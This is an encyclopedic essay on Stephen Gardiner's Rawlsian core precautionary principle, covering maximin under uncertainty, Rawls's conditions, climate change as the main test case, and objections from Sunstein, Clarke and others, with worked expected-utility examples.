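# Stephen Gardiner's Core Precautionary Principle for Catastrophic Risk

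## How the principle works

The Rawlsian core precautionary principle is a rule for choosing between options when some might end in catastrophe and nobody can say how likely that is. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed it in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) as a limited form of the precautionary principle, the broad idea that governments should act against a serious threat before science has established it. Under Gardiner's version, decision-makers compare the worst realistic outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule applies only under three conditions, which Gardiner took from the political philosopher John Rawls: reliable probabilities are unavailable, the extra gains from a riskier option matter little, and that option could lead to an outcome people can hardly accept. Gardiner's main example is climate change.

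Precautionary principles first appeared in Sweden and West Germany in the late 1960s and later spread into European Union policy and international agreements. Part of their appeal comes from cases like asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators disregarded that danger because it had not been proven, and proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. The principles also appeal to people because they resemble everyday precautions. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and critic of the principle, acknowledges in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that people buy smoke alarms and wear seatbelts without expecting a fire or a crash. Gardiner opens his article with a puzzle that earlier writers had noticed. Governments had adopted the principle quickly and widely, although nobody agreed on what it meant or when to apply it.

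### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known formulation of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, classes this as a weak principle. It is compatible with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which weights the costs and benefits of each policy by their probabilities and picks the policy with the best balance. It adds only a warning against leaving out dangers that science has not yet confirmed. A government that accepts it still has to work out which measures are cost-effective, which is hard when the size and likelihood of the damage are uncertain.

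Strong precautionary principles are more restrictive. In 1994 a European conference called "Seas at Risk" declared that if an activity's worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about its safety is sufficient to stop it, regardless of its benefits or the dangers of stopping. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, another much-quoted text, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Clarke points out that this burden is weak if proponents only have to show that the benefits probably exceed the costs, and strong if they have to show that there is no risk of serious harm at all.

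A strong precautionary principle can require contradictory actions, because precautions can also end in disaster. The philosopher Neil Manson illustrated this in 2002 with the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on cutting carbon emissions. A strong principle seems to require the United States to comply, since unchecked warming might be disastrous. But deep cuts would change how ordinary Americans live, which might conceivably lead to a global depression, then chaos, then a dictatorship. So the same principle also requires the United States not to comply. Manson compared this to an old objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that one should believe in God, however unlikely God's existence is, because heaven is at stake. The objection is that a rival god might admit only his own believers to heaven, in which case the same reasoning supports believing in him instead.

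Sunstein reaches a similar result by counting lost benefits as harms. A regulator who holds back an experimental drug for stringent testing protects patients from side effects, but if the drug works, some people die waiting for it. On either argument, a strong principle forbids both acting and not acting. Gardiner therefore wanted a principle that was more demanding than the Rio Declaration's but did not forbid every option.

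### Maximin, and why it fails as a general rule

Gardiner also needed a rule that works without probabilities. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) explains that economists distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities or can estimate them reliably, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A roll of a fair die is a case of risk. People facing uncertainty may still know something relevant. Gardiner imagines a parent weighing a job offer in a distant city and wondering how a fifteen-year-old daughter would take the move. The parent knows that close friends matter most to her and that she makes friends easily, but cannot tell whether she will meet a suitable friend there. Someone weighing a move to New Zealand with no information about the place knows far less. Decision theorists also recognize a condition called ignorance, in which people cannot even list the possible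 outcomes.

Maximin is a rule for making decisions under uncertainty. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) defines it as ranking the alternatives by their worst possible outcomes and adopting the one whose worst outcome is best. Using it requires knowing the possible outcomes and their order from best to worst, but not how likely they are or how much better one is than another.

Maximin fails as a general rule for life. The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard illustration in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). Someone living in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so taking it means flying.

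| | The plane crashes | The plane does not crash |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the New York job** | A poor job, but alive | A poor job, but alive |
| **Take the Chicago job** | Death | An excellent job, and alive |

Maximin selects the New York job because its worst outcome is a poor job, while the worst outcome of choosing the Chicago job is death. This holds no matter how safe the flight is or how good the Chicago job is. Harsanyi adds that anyone who consistently followed the rule could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

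Unlike maximin, which ignores probabilities, Harsanyi's own rule was to maximise expected utility: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose, for illustration, that death has a value of 0, the New York job 99 and the Chicago job 100. If the chance of a crash is *p*, the expected utility of going to Chicago is 100 × (1 − *p*), which is higher than New York's 99 whenever *p* is below the break-even probability of one in a hundred. At a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, Chicago's expected utility is 99.9999, so the rule favours Chicago.

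Maximin can go wrong even when no lives are at stake. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a cautious option yields 7 in one scenario and 6 in another, while a bold option yields 15 and 5. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so it selects the cautious option, because 6 is better than 5. But if the scenario with the higher payoffs has a probability of 0.99, the expected utilities are 6.99 for the cautious option and 14.90 for the bold one. Maximin would still select the cautious option if the 15 were raised to 15,000.

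Harsanyi conceded that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but he thought this happened only when the option it selects has an expected utility as high, or almost as high, as the best available. He therefore saw no independent role for maximin. Rawls thought maximin was the sensible rule to follow in a certain class of situations, which he tried to describe.

### Rawls's three conditions

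Rawls called maximin an unusual rule, at home only in special circumstances. He named three features that make a situation suitable for it:

- **The probability condition.** The person choosing has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, or has good reason to discount whatever estimates there are.
- **The gains condition.** The person "cares very little, if anything," for what might be had above the guaranteed minimum, meaning the worst that can happen under the option maximin selects.
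- **The unacceptable-outcome condition.** The options that maximin rejects have possible outcomes that one can hardly accept.

These features, he wrote, "work most effectively in combination," and the case for maximin is clearest when all of them hold to the highest degree. The better a situation fits the features, the stronger the case for maximin.

Harsanyi's example of the flight to Chicago fails two of the conditions. Death is certainly an outcome one can hardly accept, but Harsanyi stipulates that the chance of a crash is very small, so the traveller has a usable probability. He also stipulates that the Chicago job is far better, so the traveller cares a good deal about the gain. Clarke notes that neither Rawls nor Gardiner disputes Harsanyi's verdict; they hold that the example lies outside the range of cases where maximin applies.

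Rawls used the conditions in an argument about justice. He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society from an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their talents, wealth and place in society. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would allow inequalities only where these benefit everyone, including the worst off. The rival proposal was to maximise average utility. Behind the veil, nobody can estimate the odds of ending up in any particular position. Rawls's principles guarantee everyone a standing they can live with, whereas a society that maximises average utility might sacrifice some people's liberty to benefit the rest. Rawls remarks that his principles are the ones a person would choose for a society "in which his enemy is to assign him his place." The imagined enemy helps explain why people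 in the original position would attend to the worst position, though they do not believe that an enemy is in charge.

Gardiner borrows maximin as a decision rule but not Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty and maximin as a standard of fair distribution are "two very different things". Some of the best-known objections to Rawls therefore do not apply to Gardiner's principle. Harsanyi, for instance, objected that Rawls's view would give a scarce antibiotic to a patient dying of cancer, for whom it means a few more months, over an otherwise healthy patient whom it would cure. This objection concerns who should get what, which Gardiner's principle does not address.

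In another respect, Gardiner's job is harder than Rawls's. Rawls could define the original position so that his conditions hold there, but anyone who applies them to a real threat has to show that they actually hold.

The conditions also depend on one another, most clearly in the case of the guaranteed minimum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Rawls's later work, says this minimum must be acceptable in itself. Suppose a patient has an illness that will probably kill her, and an operation might cure her or might kill her sooner and more painfully. The worst case without the operation is somewhat less bad than the worst case with it, so maximin favors doing nothing. But that worst case is still an early death, so she has every reason to care about getting a better outcome. Playing safe makes sense when the safe option guarantees people an outcome they can accept, because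 only then can they reasonably be indifferent to doing better.

### From Rawls to Gardiner

Gardiner begins with a simple example. Option A leads to either $100 or a gunshot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is B, because a slap is better than a gunshot.

Knowing the probabilities could reverse the choice of B. Suppose A had a 99.99999 per cent chance of paying the $100, and B had the same chance of ending in the slap. The chance of being shot under A would then be one in ten million, and A might well be the better choice. Without such figures, B looks right, and Rawls's conditions show why. An extra $50 matters little when trying to get it means risking being shot, and a slap on the wrist is tolerable.

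Gardiner then restates the conditions for public decisions, wording the gains condition a little more loosely than Rawls does. Rawls describes a person who cares "very little, if anything" for further gains, while Gardiner describes decision-makers who care "relatively little" for them. In the 2004 article, where he sketches the same principle, Gardiner suggests that people might care little about the gains at least relative to the possible catastrophe. Hardly any public policy is costless, so Rawls's condition would almost never hold, whereas Gardiner's can hold even when the sums are large, as long as much more is at stake on the other side. The economist Jonathan Aldred later proposed a stricter reading, in which some outcomes are so bad that no amount of ordinary gain can outweigh them.

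These conditions let Gardiner answer the charge that precaution is an extreme policy. If people face a genuine possibility of disaster, care little for what they would gain by risking it and have no reliable information about the odds, then running the risk "might well seem like a foolhardy and thereby extreme option". Gardiner appeals here to judgement about cases rather than a proof from axioms of rational choice, so the argument is persuasive to the extent that a reader who pictures such a situation agrees.

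Gardiner adds a further condition to Rawls's three, which is that the outcomes considered must be realistic, so that only credible threats count. He needs it because maximin has no other way to exclude far-fetched outcomes. An expected-utility calculation gives a far-fetched disaster a tiny probability, so the disaster barely affects the result. Maximin gives every outcome considered full weight, and an inventive enough person can imagine almost any activity leading to catastrophe. Without the realism condition, a government might give up a new medicine because of a story that nobody has any reason to believe. Clarke complains that Gardiner makes little progress in drawing a principled line between realistic and unrealistic threats, and reports that Gardiner admits this. Still, a threat can be credible even when its probability is unknown. The parent in the job example cannot say how likely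 his daughter is to be lonely in the new city, but his worry is realistic.

Gardiner uses insurance as an everyday example. A family pays a modest premium every year to avoid being ruined by a fire. They would hardly notice the money they could save by not insuring, but they could not bear the uninsured loss. The example fits the gains condition and the unacceptable-outcome condition very well. It fits the probability condition less well, since insurers price policies from records of past losses. Expected utility theory can also explain the purchase, because a dollar is worth more to a ruined family than to a comfortable one. Insurance therefore shows that people find this sort of caution sensible, but it is weaker evidence that they are following maximin.

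### Comparison, and what "core" means

Strong precautionary principles lead to paradox because people apply them to one action at a time. If they find that cutting emissions could end in disaster, they rule it out, and if they find the same about not cutting emissions, they rule that out too. Under Gardiner's principle, people compare the worst realistic outcomes of the two options and choose the option whose worst outcome is less bad. As long as people can rank the worst outcomes, at least one option always remains permissible. Clarke, otherwise a critic, considers this the principle's clear advantage over all other precautionary principles.

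The realism condition also helps with Manson's scenario, in which the Kyoto Protocol leads to an American dictatorship. The scenario has to pass the same test of credibility as the climate disaster it is set against, so being imaginable is not enough.

Maximin still gives no answer when the worst cases can't be ranked, though that is better than giving two contradictory answers. Clarke mentions a choice in which one policy's worst case is extreme global warming and another's is extreme famine. People may disagree about which is worse, and there may be no rational way to settle it.

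Gardiner uses "core" to mean that the principle captures central cases of precaution, where people who favour precaution at all would expect it to apply. *There is no core to precaution*, a critical reply, quotes his claim that it tracks intuitions about "some core cases, including the paradigmatic environmental ones", and disputes that any single decision rule could capture precaution. The word does not mean that every precautionary principle contains this one, and the Rio Declaration's does not. Other critics find Gardiner's principle much too narrow for how campaigners use precaution.

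Rawls's conditions, with realism added, are most naturally read as sufficient for precaution, other things being equal, but necessary only for this particular argument for it. In 2004 Gardiner wrote that one can capture "a core use" of the precautionary principle by "restricting its application" to situations that meet Rawls's conditions. That restriction applies to one use of the principle among others, and in the 2006 article he refers only to some core cases, so precaution may also be justified elsewhere. For example, a town with good flood records fails the probability condition, but an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits may still justify building a flood wall.

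## Climate change as the main test case

Gardiner argues that climate change meets Rawls's three conditions. The climate system is so complex that nobody has reliable probabilities for the size, distribution or timing of the damage. The damage will probably be severe and may be catastrophic. Stabilising emissions would be expensive in absolute terms, but the world economy could manage it, and the cost is small compared with the damage climate change might do. In *Ethics and climate change* (2010), Gardiner repeated the argument but acknowledged that the last of these claims is more contentious than the others. He returned to the climate case in his book *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011).

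Climate science has advanced since the 2006 article. In his 2004 survey, Gardiner relied on the 2001 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The assessment projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over the century. This range reflected uncertainty about both future emissions and how strongly the climate would respond.

### Better probabilities since 2006

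Scientists express the strength of the response as climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2001 the IPCC put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The 2021 physical science volume of the panel's sixth and latest assessment gives a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range (at least a two-in-three chance) of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range (at least nine in ten) of 2 to 5°C.

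The narrowing matters most for the highest warming estimates. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman put the chance of more than 10°C of warming over roughly two centuries at about 5 per cent, and of more than 20°C at 1 per cent. The political theorist Matthew Rendall cites these estimates as grounds for concern about runaway warming. Weitzman's estimates are much harder to defend if climate sensitivity very probably lies below 5°C, although the IPCC has less confidence in that upper limit than in the lower one.

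The case that climate change meets the probability condition is therefore weaker than it was, at least for temperature. But Gardiner's claim was about damage, and estimates of its probability have improved much less. Much of the worry concerns tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system goes on changing by itself. In a 2022 review in *Science*, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that the threshold for the Greenland ice sheet lies between 0.8 and 3°C of warming above the pre-industrial level, and the threshold for the collapse of the Atlantic current that warms northern Europe between 1.4 and 8°C. The World Meteorological Organization put warming in 2024 alone at about 1.55°C, so the world may already have passed the Greenland threshold or may still be well short of it. Even knowing the thresholds would not settle how societies would cope with the consequences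 of crossing them.

The West Antarctic ice sheet shows how the last chance to prevent a disaster can pass, perhaps unnoticed, long before the disaster arrives. The philosopher Henry Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, recalls that in 2007 the IPCC did not consider the ice sheet's collapse likely in the twenty-first century. In 2014 researchers reported that the collapse had become irreversible, but would probably take another two or three hundred years, so both statements can be true.

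Gardiner also points out that most of the IPCC's probabilities rest on expert judgement rather than directly on known causal mechanisms. Someone who distrusts such probabilities could therefore still treat climate change as a case of uncertainty. Heal and Millner (2015) similarly criticise the standard economic framework for treating a probability distribution that summarises experts' beliefs exactly like one from a single well-validated model. Decision-makers then can't tell from the probabilities how well supported they are.

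If the probabilities did become good enough for the condition to fail, Gardiner's principle would no longer apply to climate change, but the case for cutting emissions could survive. Gardiner notes that many of the IPCC's probabilities are high and concern substantial damage, which seems enough to justify significant action on ordinary grounds.

### Telling a realistic catastrophe from a fanciful one

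Clarke found that Gardiner's principle lacks a way to separate realistic threats from unrealistic ones, and Shue's own precautionary principle offers one. Shue holds that people must act promptly when the possible losses are massive, the costs of prevention are not excessive, and the losses reach a "threshold likelihood". Losses reach this threshold when scientists understand the mechanism that would cause them and can see that the conditions for it are building up, even if nobody can give a precise probability. Shue also warns that people often mistake an unknown probability for a small one.

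Climate change passes this test easily. The physicist John Tyndall reported in 1861 that carbon dioxide absorbs surprising amounts of radiation, and its concentration has risen ever since. Manson's scenario, in which the Kyoto Protocol leads to an American dictatorship, does much worse because no one has a well-supported theory of how that would happen. The test is less decisive about how severe a climate disaster would be. Some of the worst scenarios depend on both ice sheets melting and civilisations collapsing, and scientists understand the causes of collapse far less well.

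### Whether anyone can care little for the cost

Sunstein thinks climate change fails the gains condition. If nations followed maximin on climate change, they would immediately spend enormous sums, energy prices would rise sharply, and unemployment and poverty would probably rise too. He argues that nobody can reasonably care little about these effects. In his view, the condition confines the principle to trivial cases, where escaping disaster costs almost nothing.

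Gardiner replies that what matters is what the guaranteed minimum contains, not how much the policy costs. He imagines a policy that removes the possibility of catastrophe and guarantees everyone a decent life, but delays the accumulation of pure luxuries by two years. The luxuries might be worth a vast amount of money, and people might still care little about the delay, given what they would get in return.

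Recent estimates come close to his two years. In the scenarios that the IPCC reviewed in 2022, limiting warming to 2°C lowers world output in 2050 by 1.3 to 2.7 per cent compared with no new climate policies, and limiting it to 1.5°C lowers output by 2.6 to 4.2 per cent. The world economy still at least doubles between 2020 and 2050. An economy that doubles in thirty years grows by about 2.3 per cent a year, so even a 4.2 per cent loss means reaching the same income a little under two years later. These figures exclude the damage that mitigation would prevent.

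This supports Gardiner's claim that the total loss would be small, but not his claim that people would lose only luxuries. Models of this kind generally assume that governments cooperate and choose the cheapest measures, which they seldom do. More importantly, a small loss in world output can include a large loss for a household that spends much of its income on fuel. Gardiner's example works because he stipulates that everyone keeps a decent quality of life. A real policy has to secure that, through compensation or cheap clean energy, before the forgone gains can be said to matter little. Gardiner accepts that deciding how to interpret this condition requires ethics, not just economics.

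### When one group pays and another faces the danger

Rawls describes a single person who gives up a gain to avoid a disaster that might have happened to her. With climate change, people alive today give up cheap energy, but most of the danger falls on people not yet born.

Because some people get the benefits and others face most of the harm, the argument has to appeal to morality rather than prudence. A selfish sixty-year-old might care a good deal about cheap flights and face hardly any of the catastrophe, so applying maximin to her own prospects could favour continuing to fly. Shue (2018) makes the moral argument in *Mitigation gambles*. When present generations refuse to cut emissions faster, they keep the savings, which are relatively minor, while later generations, who have no choice in the matter, bear all the losses, which are major. Shue considers this worse than an imprudent gamble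 because the people at risk never stood to win, whereas an ordinary gambler can at least say that the winnings might have been worth the risk to him.

Catriona McKinnon, a political philosopher, reached a similar conclusion through Rawls's theory of justice in *Runaway Climate Change* (2009). She distinguishes two Rawlsian arguments for strong precautions against climate catastrophes. One follows the reasoning behind maximin, and the other, which she thinks more powerful, concerns "unbearable strains". Rawls held that people should not agree to terms they could not honour if things turned out badly for them. Someone who did not know which generation she belonged to could hardly agree to an arrangement that might leave her living through a climate catastrophe so that earlier generations could have somewhat more. This second argument therefore depends less than Gardiner's on maximin as a rule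 of choice and more on Rawls's account of what people can fairly ask of one another. McKinnon adds that people who prefer to use probabilities may reach the same policy, and she welcomes the agreement.

The gains condition also becomes stricter in one respect when the people who pay are not the people in danger. A person who insures her own house gets protection in return for the premium, but a poor family that pays more for cooking fuel gets no such return if the benefit goes to strangers a century later. Each group that bears the cost must therefore be able to manage it, not just the world as a whole. Shue grants that the present generation carries an unfairly heavy burden because it happens to live at the last opportunity to prevent some disasters, but he denies that this makes the burden unreasonable.

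If so much depends on who is badly off, a principle about distribution might work better than maximin. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?* (Bognar 2011) proposes roughly this, basing the precautionary approach on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On that view, keeping a future person out of destitution counts for more than giving an equal benefit to a comfortable person today. Prioritarians can also avoid maximin's exclusive focus on the worst case, because large enough gains to other people still count. But prioritarianism ranks outcomes by how well off each person is, and does not by itself provide a way to choose when the probabilities of those outcomes are unknown. Bognar's principle could therefore replace the moral part of the argument more easily than the part that deals with uncertainty.

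### Many governments, many policies and no safe option

Gardiner and Shue both write as though someone could choose whether to cut emissions sharply. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) deny that such a choice exists, and say that much of their criticism also applies to their own earlier work.

They argue that no one is in a position to make the choice. A government that imposes strict climate policies may lose the next election to a party that abandons them, or may drive its heavy industry abroad. The government of a poor country cannot know how fast rich countries will cut emissions. Its safest course may be to grow richer by proven means, perhaps with domestic coal, so that its people can cope with whatever warming comes. If every poor country did this, the result would be catastrophic. Governments following maximin could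 even choose this course, since each, comparing the worst cases for its own citizens, might prefer to face a hot world rich rather than poor.

Experiments suggest that uncertainty makes this problem worse. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups play a game in which players had to cooperate to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that learning more about where the threshold lies might prompt groups to act, but only if the remaining uncertainty is very small. The game had a single round, whereas countries can watch what others do and respond. Still, the ignorance that makes Gardiner's principle applicable may also make the principle harder for governments to follow together. A defender can answer that the principle states what governments should jointly aim for, and that a goal can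 be right even when it is hard to reach. Steigleder and colleagues come close to this view. They accept that precautionary principles give powerful reasons to act against climate change, but deny that such principles can guide the choice of measures.

Their complaint about the options has more force. Callies and Moellendorf list five routes for climate policy: exceeding 2°C, shrinking the economy, relying on conventional mitigation, adding technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air, or adding technologies that reflect sunlight. Maximin can handle five options as easily as two, provided someone can say what the worst outcome of each would be. Steigleder and colleagues doubt that anyone can, because nobody knows in enough detail what a working, carbon-free energy system for the whole world would look like. Making materials such as steel, cement, plastics and ammonia produces 31 per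 cent of annual greenhouse gas emissions, against 27 per cent for electricity. In *Mitigation gambles*, Shue replies that clean energy is fast becoming competitive in developing countries such as India. The IPCC's figures support him on electricity, as the unit cost of solar power fell by about 85 per cent between 2010 and 2019. Cheaper solar power does less to reduce emissions from cement, because the chemical reaction used to make it also releases carbon dioxide.

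Ambitious mitigation may also be dangerous. Ammonia made with natural gas goes into the fertiliser that feeds much of the world, so a badly planned transition could cause hunger as well as power cuts. Gardiner's principle does take the worst case of mitigation into account. But if mitigation could itself end in catastrophe, it no longer guarantees a minimum that people can accept, and without that guarantee they lose the reason for not caring about further gains.

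In a 2019 chapter, the philosopher Eugen Pissarskoi compared Gardiner's principle with Shue's earlier one. He saw certain advantages in Gardiner's, but concluded that existing precautionary principles could not decide between the climate policies that matter, each of which might end in catastrophe. As Steigleder and colleagues summarise his argument, stabilising greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 560 parts per million of carbon dioxide might lead to only 1°C of warming or, in one climate model, to 11°C. Only a return to the pre-industrial level of 280 would rule out a climate catastrophe. But removing that much carbon dioxide would take land and water that people need for food, and the resulting conflicts could end in nuclear war. When nobody can rank the worst cases, Pissarskoi proposes choosing the option whose course people could better control. He picks the return to 280, arguing that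 people can still intervene in a social conflict but not in a runaway natural process.

Steigleder and colleagues object that one extreme model run does not verify a possibility, and that people might find it easier to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight than to stop a spreading war. The newer figures strengthen the first objection. Since 560 ppm is twice the preindustrial concentration of 280 ppm, warming of 11°C would imply a climate sensitivity of 11°C, more than double the top of the IPCC's very likely range. Under Gardiner's realism condition, this is now a reason to set the 11°C case aside, but not to ignore 3°C, the best estimate for the same concentration. Warming of 3°C is at or above the whole range that Armstrong McKay and colleagues give for Greenland's threshold.

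Without the 11°C case, there is much less reason to choose a remedy as drastic as Pissarskoi's. Governments could cut emissions quickly while protecting fertiliser supplies and poor countries' access to energy, and the worst realistic outcome of that policy might be acceptable. Gardiner's principle would then favour that policy over both unchecked emissions and a reckless transition. Steigleder and colleagues would answer that finding such a policy requires weighing many risks against one another, and they accuse climate ethicists of using the principle to avoid doing this.

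## Objections to the conditions and to the rule

### Whether people ever lack probabilities

Some critics would say that Gardiner's principle never applies, because they deny that people ever lack probabilities. The economist Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every event they can conceive of, and that we can infer these probabilities from their choices. Someone who will pay up to $10 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains tomorrow is acting as if the chance of rain were 10 per cent. On this view, often called Bayesian, a probability is just a degree of belief, so the probability condition never holds.

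Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts that choices reveal degrees of belief but denies that people should therefore rely on them. An observer could work out probabilities from his Labradors' decisions about cars and mysterious noises, but the dogs may have no idea how great the danger is. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on the figure.

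The Labrador example is a good answer to the claim that everyone already has probabilities, but a weaker one to Savage, who argued from axioms about consistent preferences that a rational person should choose as if she had them. Sunstein responds that formal work on choice under uncertainty has been inconclusive and has not ruled out maximin. He also rejects the common proposal to treat all outcomes as equally likely when nothing is known about their chances, because that assumption is as arbitrary as any other. The result can depend on how someone lists the outcomes. With an urn of blue and green balls, the proposal gives blue a chance of one half, but a person who counts light green and dark green separately gets one third.

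Economists have also complained that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Sunstein illustrates this with a choice between two options. The first almost certainly brings great wealth but has a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. The second has a 60 per cent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 per cent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second because its worst outcome is slightly less bad. Sunstein replies that the example depends on known probabilities, whereas maximin is meant for people who don't know them. Someone who can't tell whether the chance of disaster is one in a million or one in two can turn down the wealth without being infinitely risk-averse.

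This reply is less convincing when people know roughly how likely the disaster is. Sunstein concedes that if its chance lies somewhere between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, maximin could still require excessive sacrifices to avoid it. He also thinks that most regulatory problems are of this kind. Regulators can often say, for example, that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 and 5 per cent, even if they can't be more precise. Clarke similarly notes that generals have rational grounds for judging how likely a strategy is to succeed, despite the many uncertainties of war. If pure uncertainty is rare, Gardiner's principle applies only in exotic cases, though Sunstein adds that we are living with some of them.

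Gardiner's wording partly answers this objection, because the probability condition also covers estimates that people have reason to discount sharply, and a range of 1 to 5 per cent may itself be a guess. But a range that people trust can sometimes settle a decision without maximin. Sunstein imagines a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth having even at the low end of the range.

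### Which threats count as realistic

Besides the lack of a principled test, Sunstein sees a puzzle in the realism condition, because anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic is already assigning it some sort of probability. The condition seems to require information that people lack under the probability condition. The two conditions are compatible if people lack only a reliable figure for the probability, as the parent does in Gardiner's job example.

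Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, raise the harder problem of how to judge a threat when the estimate of its probability is doubtful. Suppose scientists put the chance that a substance will give someone cancer at one in a billion, which is small enough to ignore, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that their estimate is correct. Multiplying the two figures gives one in a hundred billion. This calculation wrongly makes the substance appear safer when the estimate is less reliable.

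Setting separate cut-offs for a threat's probability and for confidence in that probability leads to a different absurdity. Regulators might ignore one threat because its probability is just low enough and their confidence just high enough. But they would have to take a far less probable threat seriously because their confidence in that estimate was slightly too low.

One solution is to keep the worst case fixed. Poor evidence is a reason for more caution when it means that things could turn out worse than expected. If models project that the North Sea will rise by at most a metre this century, doubts about them are a reason to consider a rise of two metres. But once two metres is the worst case, weak evidence for it makes it less credible, and multiplying gives the right result.

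This works for the sea but not for the cancer example, where the outcome is fixed from the start and only its probability is in doubt. There, the multiplication wrongly leaves out the 99 per cent chance that the scientists are wrong. Suppose the chance of cancer is one in a thousand if they are wrong. The overall chance is then 0.01 × 0.000000001 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about one in a thousand, so doubt about the estimate now makes the substance look more dangerous. But often nobody knows how great the danger would be if the estimate were wrong. Regulators then have to rely on rougher signs that a threat is credible, such as the known mechanism that Shue looks for, a precedent or agreement between independent lines of evidence.

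Carter and Peterson also ask whose view of the damage should count. It seems reasonable to demand less evidence when more is at stake, but people disagree about the stakes. In 2012 a $15 million highway project in Texas stopped for several weeks because a spider believed extinct had turned up on the site. Environmentalists thought its extinction would be a serious loss, but the construction workers did not. If one person's alarm were enough to lower the standard of evidence, the standard would be low for almost everything. Gardiner's unacceptable-outcome condition raises the same question, since someone has to judge which outcomes people can hardly accept. The question matters less for the catastrophes he has in mind, which would be unacceptable to nearly everyone.

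### Whether opponents of a technology care about its benefits

Clarke considers the gains condition the most limiting of the four, and his example is genetically modified crops. Supporters say the crops could give humanity a secure food supply. Opponents reply that the crops probably won't provide it, that there are other ways to get it, and that the dangers are greater than supporters admit, but they don't deny that food security is important. Gardiner had suggested that disputes about the benefits could be read as disputes about whether the gains condition holds. Clarke finds this highly implausible, because people who work so hard to show that the crops won't secure the food supply evidently care about securing it.

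Gardiner's suggestion works for one of these arguments. If the world can feed itself without modified crops, the guaranteed minimum already includes enough food, and someone can care a great deal about hunger while caring little about what the crops would add. The suggestion doesn't work for the argument that the crops will probably fail, because that argument relies on a probability, and people applying Gardiner's principle are supposed to lack probabilities.

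Aldred (2013) argues in *Justifying precautionary policies* that some flexible combination of uncertainty and incommensurability can justify precaution. Outcomes are incommensurable when people can't measure their value on a common scale. This gives opponents of genetically modified crops another defence, because they could value cheap food highly and still refuse to trade it against irreversible damage to nature.

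Aldred's reading makes the gains condition easier to meet, but it is hard to apply consistently. People accept a small risk of death when they fly to better jobs, as Harsanyi's traveller does, even though death is an obvious candidate for an outcome that no ordinary gain can outweigh. If no gain could compensate for a chance of some outcome, even the tiniest chance of it would settle the choice. A good test of which threats are realistic therefore matters even more on Aldred's reading.

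### How much the gains condition leaves to decide

The break-even probability shows how far to accept Sunstein's charge that the gains condition confines the principle to trivial cases.

Suppose that a gamble ends either in a good outcome, worth *G*, or in a catastrophe, worth *L*, while a safe option is certain to yield *m*. If the chance of catastrophe is *q*, the expected utility of the gamble is (1 − *q*)*G* + *qL*. Setting this equal to *m* and solving for *q* gives the break-even probability:

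*q* = (*G* − *m*) / (*G* − *L*)

The gamble has the higher expected utility if the probability of catastrophe is below this threshold, and the safe option does if it is above. The table sets *m* to 100 and *L* to −10,000.

| Good outcome (*G*) | Gain over the safe option | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | about 0.01% |
| 110 | 10 | about 0.1% |
| 400 | 300 | about 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | about 8.2% |

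Suppose regulators know only that the chance of catastrophe is between 1 and 5 per cent. If the good outcome is worth 101, even the bottom of that range is about a hundred times the break-even probability, so the safe option is better and a more exact estimate would not change that. If the good outcome is worth 1,000, the gamble is better throughout the range. Regulators need a more precise figure only if the break-even probability falls inside the range, as it does when the good outcome is worth 400. So the smaller the gain, the less regulators need to know about the odds to choose the safe option.

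The formula also supports Gardiner's looser wording of the condition, under which expensive precautions can qualify. The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of the gain to the loss, so multiplying every value by a billion does not change it.

In another respect, though, Sunstein's charge has some force. When people know that catastrophe is likelier than the break-even probability, expected utility theory already favours the safe option, so they don't need maximin. Gardiner's principle makes a difference when they can't tell whether the probability is above or below break-even. With a good outcome of 101, playing safe can leave them at most 1 worse off than gambling, while gambling can leave them 10,100 worse off than playing safe. This is a strong reason for caution that requires no probabilities, but it doesn't prove that caution is right, since the unknown chance of catastrophe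 might be one in a billion.

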